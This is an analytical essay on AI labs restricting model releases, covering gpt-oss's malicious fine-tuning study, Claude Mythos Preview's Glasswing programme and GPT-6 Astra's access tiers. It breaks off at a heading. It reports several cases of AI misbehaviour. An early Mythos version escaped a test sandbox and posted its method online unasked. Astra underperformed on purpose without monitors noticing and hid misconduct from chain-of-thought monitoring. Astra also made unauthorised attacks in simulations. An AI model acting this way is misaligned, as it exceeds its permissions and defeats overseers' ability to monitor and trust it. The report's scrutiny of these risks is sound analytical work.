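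Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's new open-weight model twice. In June he said that the research team had found something unexpected that was worth waiting for. On 11 July, a week before the next planned date, he wrote that OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and that it could not take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters.

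OpenAI published a study of the risks, which makes its explanation for the July delay more credible than a promise of testing alone would have. It may also have had a commercial motive, since Moonshot AI released its open-weight model Kimi K2 that same week and OpenAI would not have wanted to launch something weaker.

Dates in the study suggest that some of the work came before the postponement and some after it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) left Kimi K2 out of one set of biology tests because it was released after those tests were complete. They included it in other tests, which they must have run later. During the same weeks, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability in biology, its label for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI therefore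 had a specific reason to re-examine an open-weight model that it could not recall once released.

### Making the model as dangerous as possible

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could train gpt-oss further but could not build a similar model from scratch. They then took this attacker's role and used OpenAI's own methods to train the larger gpt-oss model further, a procedure they call malicious fine-tuning.

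They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced its refusal rate to nearly zero while preserving its general abilities. For biology, they trained it to search the web while answering and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols containing errors that another OpenAI model had inserted for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text.

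They compared the result with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold. In biology, they also compared it with open-weight models already available to download.

| Test of the fine-tuned gpt-oss | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten practical knowledge in biology | 1 point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
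| Long answers about creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Faults in unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four tests run with the non-profit SecureBio | About equal on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web search |
| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both scored zero without hints | Not compared |

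Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already public but would not substantially advance them. Their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The comparison with open models probably overstates the increase, because OpenAI gave the extra training only to gpt-oss, and an attacker could also fine-tune DeepSeek R1. Without web search, the condition closest to that of the other open models, at least one of them equalled or nearly equalled the original gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. However, the researchers used fairly little training data and simple software tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did.

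The biology comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it looks because it assumes that the safeguards on OpenAI's API give no protection. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 trained not to refuse, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the public version. But OpenAI had argued since 2020 that an API was safer because the company could watch for misuse and stop it. If that is right, a slightly weaker model that nobody supervises could be more useful to an attacker than o3.

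The cybersecurity tests compared gpt-oss only with o3, so they can't show whether it added to the hacking ability of existing open models. They do show that its own ability was limited. The fine-tuned model usually failed for ordinary reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75 per cent of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a copy of some software for flaws, but would risk being noticed on a live system.

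OpenAI removed hazardous biological material from gpt-oss's training data and cut several other biology datasets roughly in half. This safeguard did less than the company might have hoped, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved.

The study assesses marginal risk more completely than most of the studies Kapoor and colleagues had criticised. It specifies the attacker, measures the added ability against named alternatives and lists its uncertainties. But it measures added risk only by test scores and doesn't estimate how well defences outside the model, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA, would work. It advises developers to consider absolute risk as well, because small increases can compound from one release to the next.

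OpenAI's conduct in July and August 2025 fits its safety explanation fairly well. It named the threat, tested the weights it was about to publish, and released them when the results were acceptable. The tests also showed that gpt-oss was generally weaker than o3, so OpenAI could give it away and still have a better model to sell. The tests help explain when OpenAI released the model, but competition from DeepSeek better explains why it wanted to release one at all.

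### Is fear of AI a weapon against open competitors?

In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, so they were spreading fear that AI could cause human extinction. He said lobbyists were using this fear to argue for laws that would badly damage open source. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI.

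Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that his leaving Google to speak freely about the threat to humanity did not fit the idea of a conspiracy by big technology companies. Hassabis also rejected LeCun's accusation. Hassabis's January 2016 email to Musk is better evidence than his public denial, because in it he privately called open-sourcing AI dangerous, years before there were chatbots to sell.

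Hinton's answer shows that people with nothing to gain also fear open models, but companies could still exploit that fear. A company can believe that open models are dangerous and also notice that restricting them would remove its cheapest competitors. LeCun had an interest too, since he worked for Meta, which was then gaining from openness.

Fight for the Future (2026), a campaign group that has tried to destroy what it calls Meta's surveillance capitalist business structure, nevertheless agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI was vital to keep oligarchs from controlling everything. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute attacked Meta's plans, but he also told Fortune (2026) that governments should facilitate a pause in advanced AI development. A pause would bind OpenAI and Anthropic too, so he was unlikely to be arguing on behalf of closed labs.

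Independent assessments have become more cautious as open models have improved. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government prepare to act if this changed. A year later, Özcan and colleagues had still seen no widespread catastrophic misuse, but thought that waiting for clear evidence of harm would be a mistake. They proposed that developers open a model only after showing that it was safe enough. The machine learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in Zhang 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). If Krueger is right, a developer following a strict version of Özcan and colleagues' rule might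 never be able to publish a capable model. Toh and Jain accept that result for the most advanced systems, whose weights they would keep from public download.

Keeping capable models closed can also hurt defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial tools such as Anthropic's Claude Opus, which treated the logs as potentially malicious. It turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model it could run on its own machines, according to The Indian Express' *Personal AI for everyone, billions for data centres*. A closed developer could fix this problem by giving vetted defenders a less restricted version, but Hugging Face would have had to arrange that before the attack.

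The charge of self-interest is easiest to test against specific proposals. On 27 July 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic wanted safety testing of "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". In August, however, the Trump administration told developers that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to two people quoted in The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). Meta's open-weight models therefore avoid tests that its competitors' closed models may face.

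How fairly Amodei's proposal treats open and closed models depends largely on what the tests measure. If a model passes by refusing dangerous requests, open-weight developers get credit for safeguards that users can remove. If its safeguards must survive retraining by users, open models may always fail, while the test would barely apply to closed ones. A fairer test would measure how much help a determined attacker could get from each model in practice, by retraining an open one or getting past a closed one's safeguards and monitoring.

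## Claude Mythos Preview and its restricted release, 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable language model so far, and said that it would not offer the model to the public. Anthropic sells access to its models but keeps their weights private, and in this case it withheld public access too. It still published a 244-page *System Card* (2026), which attributes the decision "largely" to the model's cybersecurity skills, so there may have been other reasons.

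To attack a program, someone has to find a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could use) and then develop an exploit (a working way to use it). Defenders can start on a repair once the vulnerability is found. Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was far ahead of earlier models at both finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and much of the later argument about the model came from treating the two skills as one.

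Anthropic's safety rules did not require the restriction. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company handles catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and according to a footnote in the system card, the decision did not stem from that policy. The policy may have omitted a serious danger it should have covered, or Anthropic may have acted on a specific hazard outside the policy's scope. Either way, outsiders could not use the policy to predict whether Anthropic would withhold the next model with the same skills.

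### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing, under terms that limited its use to cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

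Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software, $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

The partners were supposed to find and fix flaws before other developers' models caught up, which Anthropic expected to happen soon. It had not trained Mythos Preview specifically to attack software. The skill had come with general improvements in coding and reasoning that its competitors were also pursuing. A head start is useful against this kind of danger because software makers can patch flaws, whereas there was no similar fix for the fake news that worried OpenAI in 2019.

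Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it wanted customers to be able to use models of the same class eventually, once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try the safeguards first on an upcoming Claude Opus model that posed less risk, and it promised to report publicly on Glasswing within 90 days. It did not say how reliable the safeguards had to be or how much software the partners had to repair first, so outsiders could not judge when the conditions for a wider release had been met.

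Anthropic monitored the partners' use of the model but did not block anything. It used classifiers to look for three kinds of request: those that almost never have an innocent purpose, such as writing a computer worm; exploit development, which sometimes has one; and searching for vulnerabilities, which usually does. In a general release, Anthropic planned to block the first kind and most of the second. A filter that strict would hinder security teams testing their own systems, which is a good reason to give only selected users access instead.

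### What Anthropic found

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described some of the flaws. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Anthropic ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times, which cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

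In FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video, the model found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Carlini and colleagues did not rate the flaw as critical and thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack. A flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system, was much more serious because it let someone without an account take complete control of a machine. That flaw was 17 years old, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, daily.dev's summary of the findings.

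The most widely shared comparison involved the Firefox browser. Anthropic had asked Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best model, to write exploits for flaws that Opus had found in Firefox 147. Opus succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

The improvement over Opus 4.6 was large, but smaller than "181 against 2" suggests. The system card describes a test of 250 attempts, five for each of 50 groups of crashes. If the 181 successes come from that test, the success rate was about 72 per cent. But nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed in Firefox 148. The test also used only the part of the browser that runs code from web pages, without the barriers that normally contain an attack. Anthropic then removed the two easiest flaws and ran the test again, and Mythos Preview still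 did better than the older models. Overall, it could exploit four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one, unreliably.

Anthropic also claimed to have found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, but readers had to take much more of this on trust. Over 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities were still unrepaired, so Anthropic could not responsibly describe them. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, they published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from the unpublished reports. Once Anthropic releases a report, anyone can recompute its code and confirm that the text hasn't changed since April, though this doesn't show that the flaw was serious.

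They had also asked outside contractors to review 198 of the model's reports. The contractors agreed exactly with its rating of severity in 89 per cent of cases. Anthropic's later figures, from a much larger group of reports, were less flattering. Ottenheimer, in *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, had complained that the system card's cybersecurity section contained no count of new vulnerabilities, no list of them and no false-positive rate. When Anthropic published totals for open-source software, Ottenheimer separated what people had checked from what the model had merely reported:

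| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities reported by the model | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Found to be real and of high or critical severity | 1,094 |

About 91 per cent of the checked reports described real flaws, but only 62 per cent described flaws as serious as the model had rated them. Confirmed serious flaws numbered more than a thousand, which is a lot for one programme to find. They made up less than 5 per cent of the largest total, but most of the rest had not been checked.

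### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI had also built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, and completed an average of 22 steps across its attempts. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

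AISI later received a newer version of the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the results from May. The second simulation, "Cooling Tower", represents an attack on industrial equipment.

| Model | Finished The Last Ones | Finished Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, version reported in April | 3 of 10 attempts | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
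| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | None |

These tests support a narrower claim than Anthropic's. The simulated networks had no defenders watching them, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended businesses once it had access to their networks, and that nobody could yet say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Many hospitals and schools would count as poorly defended, so this finding justifies some caution.

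By May another company's model, GPT-5.5, had equalled the version of Mythos Preview that AISI first tested, which raises the question of how much additional risk releasing Mythos Preview would create. Critics pointed out that GPT-5.5's launch had caused no catastrophe. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, explains part of the confusion. Many comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, while Glasswing's partners had a stronger one. Others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum, where a large difference in ability produces only a small difference in score.

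Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development. It estimated that the partners' version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. If the trend continued, an ordinary leading model would match Mythos Preview before the end of the year. Withholding it could therefore protect the public for some months at most, and was worthwhile only if defenders used that time well.

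Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at *finding* vulnerabilities. Across 21 notable organisations, newly recorded serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 per cent in April and 262 per cent in May. But Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. AISLE, a start-up, claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* disagrees, calling the discovery of unknown vulnerabilities the model's most significant advance.

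Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in May, in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, that Mythos Preview's ability to develop exploits was one of the main reasons for its restricted release. Anthropic was most worried that the model could turn flaws into parts of an attack and then combine them. The strongest independent evidence also concerns this ability.

Glasswing looks a little less necessary if older models could already find most of the flaws, because software makers could have started repairing them earlier with tools anyone could buy. In Epoch AI's assessment, Mythos Preview still helped because it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered. A model that can write an exploit can use it to check whether a suspected flaw is real, which saves users a lot of work.

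### The scan of curl

The most detailed account from outside the partnership concerns curl, a program for transferring data over the internet that runs in phones, cars and televisions. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation and signed a contract, but he never got access. Weeks later, someone who had access ran the model on curl for him and sent him a report.

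Mythos Preview examined about 178,000 lines of curl's code and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. In *mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) explained that his team agreed with one, which it rated low severity. Three were false positives, because curl's documentation already described the behaviour, and the other was an ordinary bug. The model's report also described about twenty bugs it classified as non-security, with hardly any mistakes.

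Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model "was primarily marketing". Other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including perhaps a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities, and he saw no sign that Mythos Preview was significantly better. He added that he could speak only about curl.

His evidence on discovery is good, but the counts don't compare the tools fairly because, as he acknowledged, the earlier tools had already removed the easier flaws. Somebody else had also run the model, so he could not know how thoroughly it had been used. The scan seems to have missed some vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a community effort after the scan led to fixes for 18 vulnerabilities, four of medium severity and the rest low. One was 25 years old, so it must have been in curl when Mythos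 Preview examined it.

Stenberg and AISI tested different things, so both can be right. The curl scan provides very little evidence about exploit development. A model that finds one minor flaw in exceptionally well-tested code might still be very dangerous to the many organisations that run old software with known flaws.

Stenberg judged Anthropic's tools again in November, when the company's free scanning service for open-source projects sent him 45 claimed vulnerabilities. He writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that his team confirmed five, all of low severity. It classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as no bug at all. The last report had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the flaw it warned about. Stenberg did not know which model the service used, and curl had become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability. He considered the reports high in quality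 but thought far too many problems were labelled vulnerabilities.

The reports also took a lot of work to handle. Each was long, most of the suggested patches needed human effort, and eleven of the problems were still open when Stenberg wrote. If other projects are in the same position, the work of fixing problems limits the value of a head start more than the work of finding them. Anthropic's donations to open-source groups, meant to help maintainers respond, equalled 4 per cent of the value of the model credits it promised.

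### Was it publicity?

Stenberg was one of many who suspected a marketing campaign. In the news article *Anthropic's Mythos and the PR battle over AI risk*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the research group AI Now Institute, said that Anthropic had not substantiated the model's abilities and that vague marketing language can obscure the evidence. In an earlier interview about Anthropic's safety policy, reproduced in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she accused the company of using a "veneer of safety" to market itself.

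On the day of the announcement, Khlaaf had a strong case. Anthropic had chosen the examples and run most of the tests, and it could not yet describe most of the flaws. The claim about thousands of serious vulnerabilities remained weakly supported until people had checked many of them. But within about a week, AISI's tests confirmed that the model was better than its predecessors at carrying out attacks.

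That evidence counts more heavily against critics who thought the model was nothing new. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport wrote that some early tests suggested the model was a version of Opus 4.6 tuned to do better on a handful of benchmarks. That claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's results or Epoch AI's later review. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more generally that readers should treat the documents released with a new model as advertising. This is a sensible reason to look for outside tests, but the documents may still be accurate.

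Anthropic got some publicity before it announced the model, when a misconfigured publishing system accidentally exposed a draft blog post about it. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that the draft warned of coming models that would "far outpace the efforts of defenders". The official announcement drew more publicity, and in it Anthropic told potential customers that it had the best programming model in existence.

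The restricted release was probably not purely a publicity stunt. Anthropic gave the model to a government institute that was free to report disappointing results, and to dozens of companies whose engineers could tell whether it worked. It also published the model's failures. According to the system card, testers asked an early version to escape from a closed computer system. It did, and then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. That account attracted attention, but it was unlikely to reassure business customers.

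thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, defended the decision by contrasting it with GPT-2. In 2019 OpenAI had acted on a general precaution, whereas Anthropic feared a specific result, that anyone with a credit card could attack nearly all the world's software. The named threat does make Anthropic's case stronger. thezvi also called Mythos Preview the first model withheld in this way since GPT-2, which overlooks Imagen and Voicebox.

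### Computing power and cost

Anthropic might also have restricted the model because it lacked the capacity to serve everyone. Large models need many chips, and security work involves heavy use. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated attacks and found that Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. At Glasswing's prices, an attempt of that length would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on the mix of input and output tokens.

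A chip shortage would explain why Anthropic gave so few users access, but it explains the terms of access less well. A company with too few chips can raise its prices, limit each customer's use or start a waiting list. Anthropic restricted what partners could do with the model, so even a partner willing to pay could not use it to write ordinary software. It also offered $100 million of free usage, enough for at least 8,000 attempts as long as AISI's, whereas a company that only wanted the most money from scarce chips would have sold that capacity to the highest bidder.

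Limited computing capacity could still explain the restricted release. The credits cost Anthropic less than their list price, and serving about 50 organisations takes far less capacity than serving the public. If Anthropic could not have met public demand in April anyway, it gave up little by withholding the model, so the decision is weaker evidence that its safety concerns were sincere. Anthropic could settle much of the question by publishing how much computing capacity it had that month and how much a general release would have needed.

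High running costs also affect the safety argument. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) discusses Drew Breunig's observation that AISI got better results the more it spent on tokens. If that continues, defenders have to spend more on finding exploits in their systems than attackers do. Reserving scarce computing power for defenders would then be a safety measure in its own right, but outsiders would find it very hard to distinguish from ordinary rationing. A high price alone would not be enough protection, because a few thousand dollars might deter a bored teenager but is little to a criminal group that expects a large ransom.

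### Advantages for the partners and for Anthropic

Project Glasswing gave its members access to Mythos Preview, which competitors outside the programme, such as smaller security companies, could not buy. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, said that leading AI models, including Mythos Preview and some of OpenAI's, had done the equivalent of a year's testing for weaknesses in under three weeks. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also had a business interest, because participants could use the model through the three companies' cloud services.

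The partners are nevertheless roughly those one would expect if the aim was defence. They maintain operating systems, browsers, network equipment and cloud services that billions of people depend on, so a fix by one of them reaches many users at once. Google and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic in AI, and a company that cared mainly about its lead would be unlikely to let them study its best model before the public could.

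The arrangement was weaker at giving access to people with little money or influence. Anthropic invited open-source maintainers to apply, but the developer of a program with more than twenty billion installations got a report from an intermediary instead of the model. This kind of delay suggests poor organisation more than favouritism, though the effect on a maintainer is the same. By early June, Anthropic had invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

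Anthropic had the model longest. Its staff began to use an early version widely on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, after a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage internal systems. In a survey, technical staff estimated that it made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic thought this less than doubled its research progress, because experiments also need computing power. Even so, a lab that worries about a race between developers gains ground in that race when it withholds its best model from the public but uses it privately.

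Anthropic also withheld some research details from the system card. It had to judge whether AI was already speeding up its work enough to cross a threshold in its safety policy. Its models had been improving faster than before, and it attributed the change to advances made by people, not by AI. It called interviews with the researchers its most direct evidence, but described the details as "research-sensitive" and gave them only to external reviewers. This fits the company's practice of keeping capabilities research private, but here it also prevents the public from checking the facts behind part of Anthropic's argument that the model is safe. Sharing the details with reviewers reduces this problem, and Anthropic is not known to have done the same for its unpublished papers.

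### Mythos 5, Fable 5 and the access tiers

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and introduced Claude Fable 5, which used the same technology with different safeguards. Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cybersecurity, according to Epoch AI. In one set of simulated attacks, it succeeded 36.7 per cent of the time, compared with 29.2 per cent for Mythos Preview and 16.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8.

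Anthropic had said in April that better safeguards would allow wider use of such models, so offering the technology in two forms was consistent with its plan. But nine weeks was little time to fix flaws in the world's software, so the case for wider access depended almost entirely on the safeguards. Because Anthropic had never said how well they had to work, nobody outside the company could confirm that they were good enough. Epoch AI thought that releasing these abilities widely without safeguards would probably force software makers to patch flaws much faster or face many more successful attacks.

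The US government also applied export controls to Mythos. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* describes a continuing dispute between the company and the government, in which the legal basis for the controls was unprecedented and contested. When the law limits who may use a model, the restriction doesn't show what the developer would have chosen.

On 6 October Anthropic replaced much of the original arrangement with an expanded Cyber Verification Program. Security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access, depending on their work, and those who qualify get models that block fewer requests, including Mythos 5.1. Glasswing's members moved to a level called Specialized Access. The program is fairer than a list of invited companies because applicants can find out what kind of work qualifies. It is also better explained by concern about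 misuse than by a shortage of chips, since Anthropic sorts applicants by what they do rather than what they can pay. OpenAI similarly separated public from vetted users for GPT-6 Astra.

### Fable 5's limit on AI development

Anthropic also withheld outputs with Fable 5, limiting how the model responded to requests about building advanced AI. It did not tell users at first, and it later changed the arrangement. The danger in this case was speeding up AI development rather than enabling hacking. Anyone could use a model that can explain how to make other models more capable to get the kind of methods that Anthropic declines to publish.

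The limit is as relevant to competition as it is to that threat. People who ask for help with building advanced AI often work for Anthropic's rivals, or may start companies that become rivals. Safety researchers need similar help, because they train and alter models to study how the models fail. The safety explanation would be more convincing if Anthropic exempted verified safety researchers, as it does security professionals, and less convincing if it exempted paying customers.

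Applying the limit without notice is harder to defend than the limit itself. A user who gets an open refusal can turn to another model. If the model instead gives weaker help and the user doesn't know why, she may conclude that her idea is bad, or publish a comparison that underrates the model. A developer worried about people getting around a filter can still announce that the limit exists without explaining how it detects requests.

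## GPT-6 Astra and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026

Four months after Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI announced that Astra, a model still in development, might be able to break into well-protected computer systems on its own. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra within a month but limited the strongest cybersecurity features to a small group because people might misuse them. At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had taken unauthorised actions in tests.

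### What "Critical" means

Since December 2023 OpenAI has used a set of rules called the Preparedness Framework to decide which safeguards a model needs. The rules cover several kinds of danger, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that can improve itself. The levels that matter here are High and Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

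- Without human help, it can find flaws of every severity that the software's makers don't know about, in many well-defended real systems, and develop working ways to exploit them.
- Given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish.

When a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must protect it during development as well as at release. A thief could steal the weights before launch, and the model could do damage during a badly isolated test. OpenAI may still release the model once it believes that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". OpenAI itself judges both the danger and the safeguards.

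This still gave outsiders more information than they had with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted for reasons outside its main safety policy. Anyone who had read OpenAI's framework could have predicted that OpenAI would add extra safeguards to a Critical model, but not which customers would lose which features.

### From warning to release in 27 days

OpenAI issued its first warning on 7 August. The night before, after several days of tests and expert advice, it had concluded that it could not rule out that Astra met the definition of the Critical level. It had not yet established that Astra did, but it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet new security requirements. It also strengthened protection of the model's weights, restricted its access to networks and tools, and began monitoring its reasoning and actions wherever it worked as an agent.

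The delay was also partly due to a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the incident and Astra's test results as reasons for strengthening its safeguards. OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August.

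On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, a level it had not given any model before. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. Two days later OpenAI began releasing Astra. Organisations in its Daybreak Access programme got access first, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

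| User | Planned access to GPT-6 Astra at launch |
|---|---|
| Paying customers and developers | General use, with limits on risky cybersecurity requests |
| Accounts that OpenAI considered higher risk | General use, with a wider range of refusals |
| A small group of testers | Advanced cybersecurity work from the start |
| Defenders admitted to Daybreak Blue | Advanced cybersecurity work, after the testers |

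These tiers fit the threat fairly well. A company that wants a model to edit spreadsheets doesn't need it to write attacks on browsers, so OpenAI can sell spreadsheet editing widely and let only people it has checked use the model to write attacks. The division depends on how well the public version refuses forbidden requests. In a test with prompts designed to get round its rules, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 would succeed is about 83 per cent (1 − 0.915²⁰ ≈ 0.83). OpenAI therefore added filters outside the model and monitored behaviour across conversations.

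The safeguards also made the product worse. OpenAI warned that they could wrongly interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, a user might be able to review the flagged action and continue, but in the API the task would stop, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported. Monitoring every task in which the model used tools took significant computing power. A company that was mainly short of chips would have been unlikely to add this monitoring while opening the model to all its paying customers.

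OpenAI used the model's danger in its advertising. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed a perfect score on a test of writing exploits among the model's achievements, although ordinary customers would not get that skill. Wanting publicity may explain why OpenAI boasted about the score, but it does not explain why the company accepted a less convenient product.

OpenAI expected the restrictions to cause more friction at first than it ultimately wanted and planned to widen access for defenders, but it set no measurable condition for doing so. In November it tightened the default limits instead. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the newer GPT-6.2 models were better than GPT-6 Astra at exploiting flaws but less useful for permitted security work, because OpenAI had made them refuse more. Tightening the limits as the models became more skilled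 is consistent with concern about misuse, and it made the new models less attractive to security professionals.

### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a detailed and partly unflattering account of the model's behaviour. It reports that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal misconduct in its chain of thought, and that when testers told it to do badly on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. This behaviour weakened one of OpenAI's safeguards, so the company had little commercial reason to disclose it. The card also includes outside tests by AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models.

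OpenAI said almost nothing about how it had built the model. In the section on data and training, it wrote that it had used diverse datasets, filtered them to reduce personal information and trained the model to reason through reinforcement learning. It did not state the model's size, the computing power used or the sources of the data. The GPT-4 report at least gave competition and safety as reasons for such omissions, but this section gives none. The case for restricting Astra's hacking skills doesn't justify these omissions, just as the risk of misuse didn't justify those in the GPT-4 report.

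OpenAI also had to qualify its claims about the model's good behaviour. It had tested whether models given very hard hacking tasks would attack decoy systems outside the task, and Astra never did. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave a figure of 56 per cent on 1 September and 48 per cent in the launch post, apparently for the same kind of test. On 9 September it revised the system card to explain how the test related to Astra's training, and warned that the absence of observed failures does not prove that a model is reliable elsewhere.

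AISI's results show why the warning was needed. In its simulations, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The two sets of tests used different situations, so they don't contradict each other. But OpenAI's launch post called Astra the world's "most intelligent and aligned model", and a buyer who read only that post would not have expected AISI's result.

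### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

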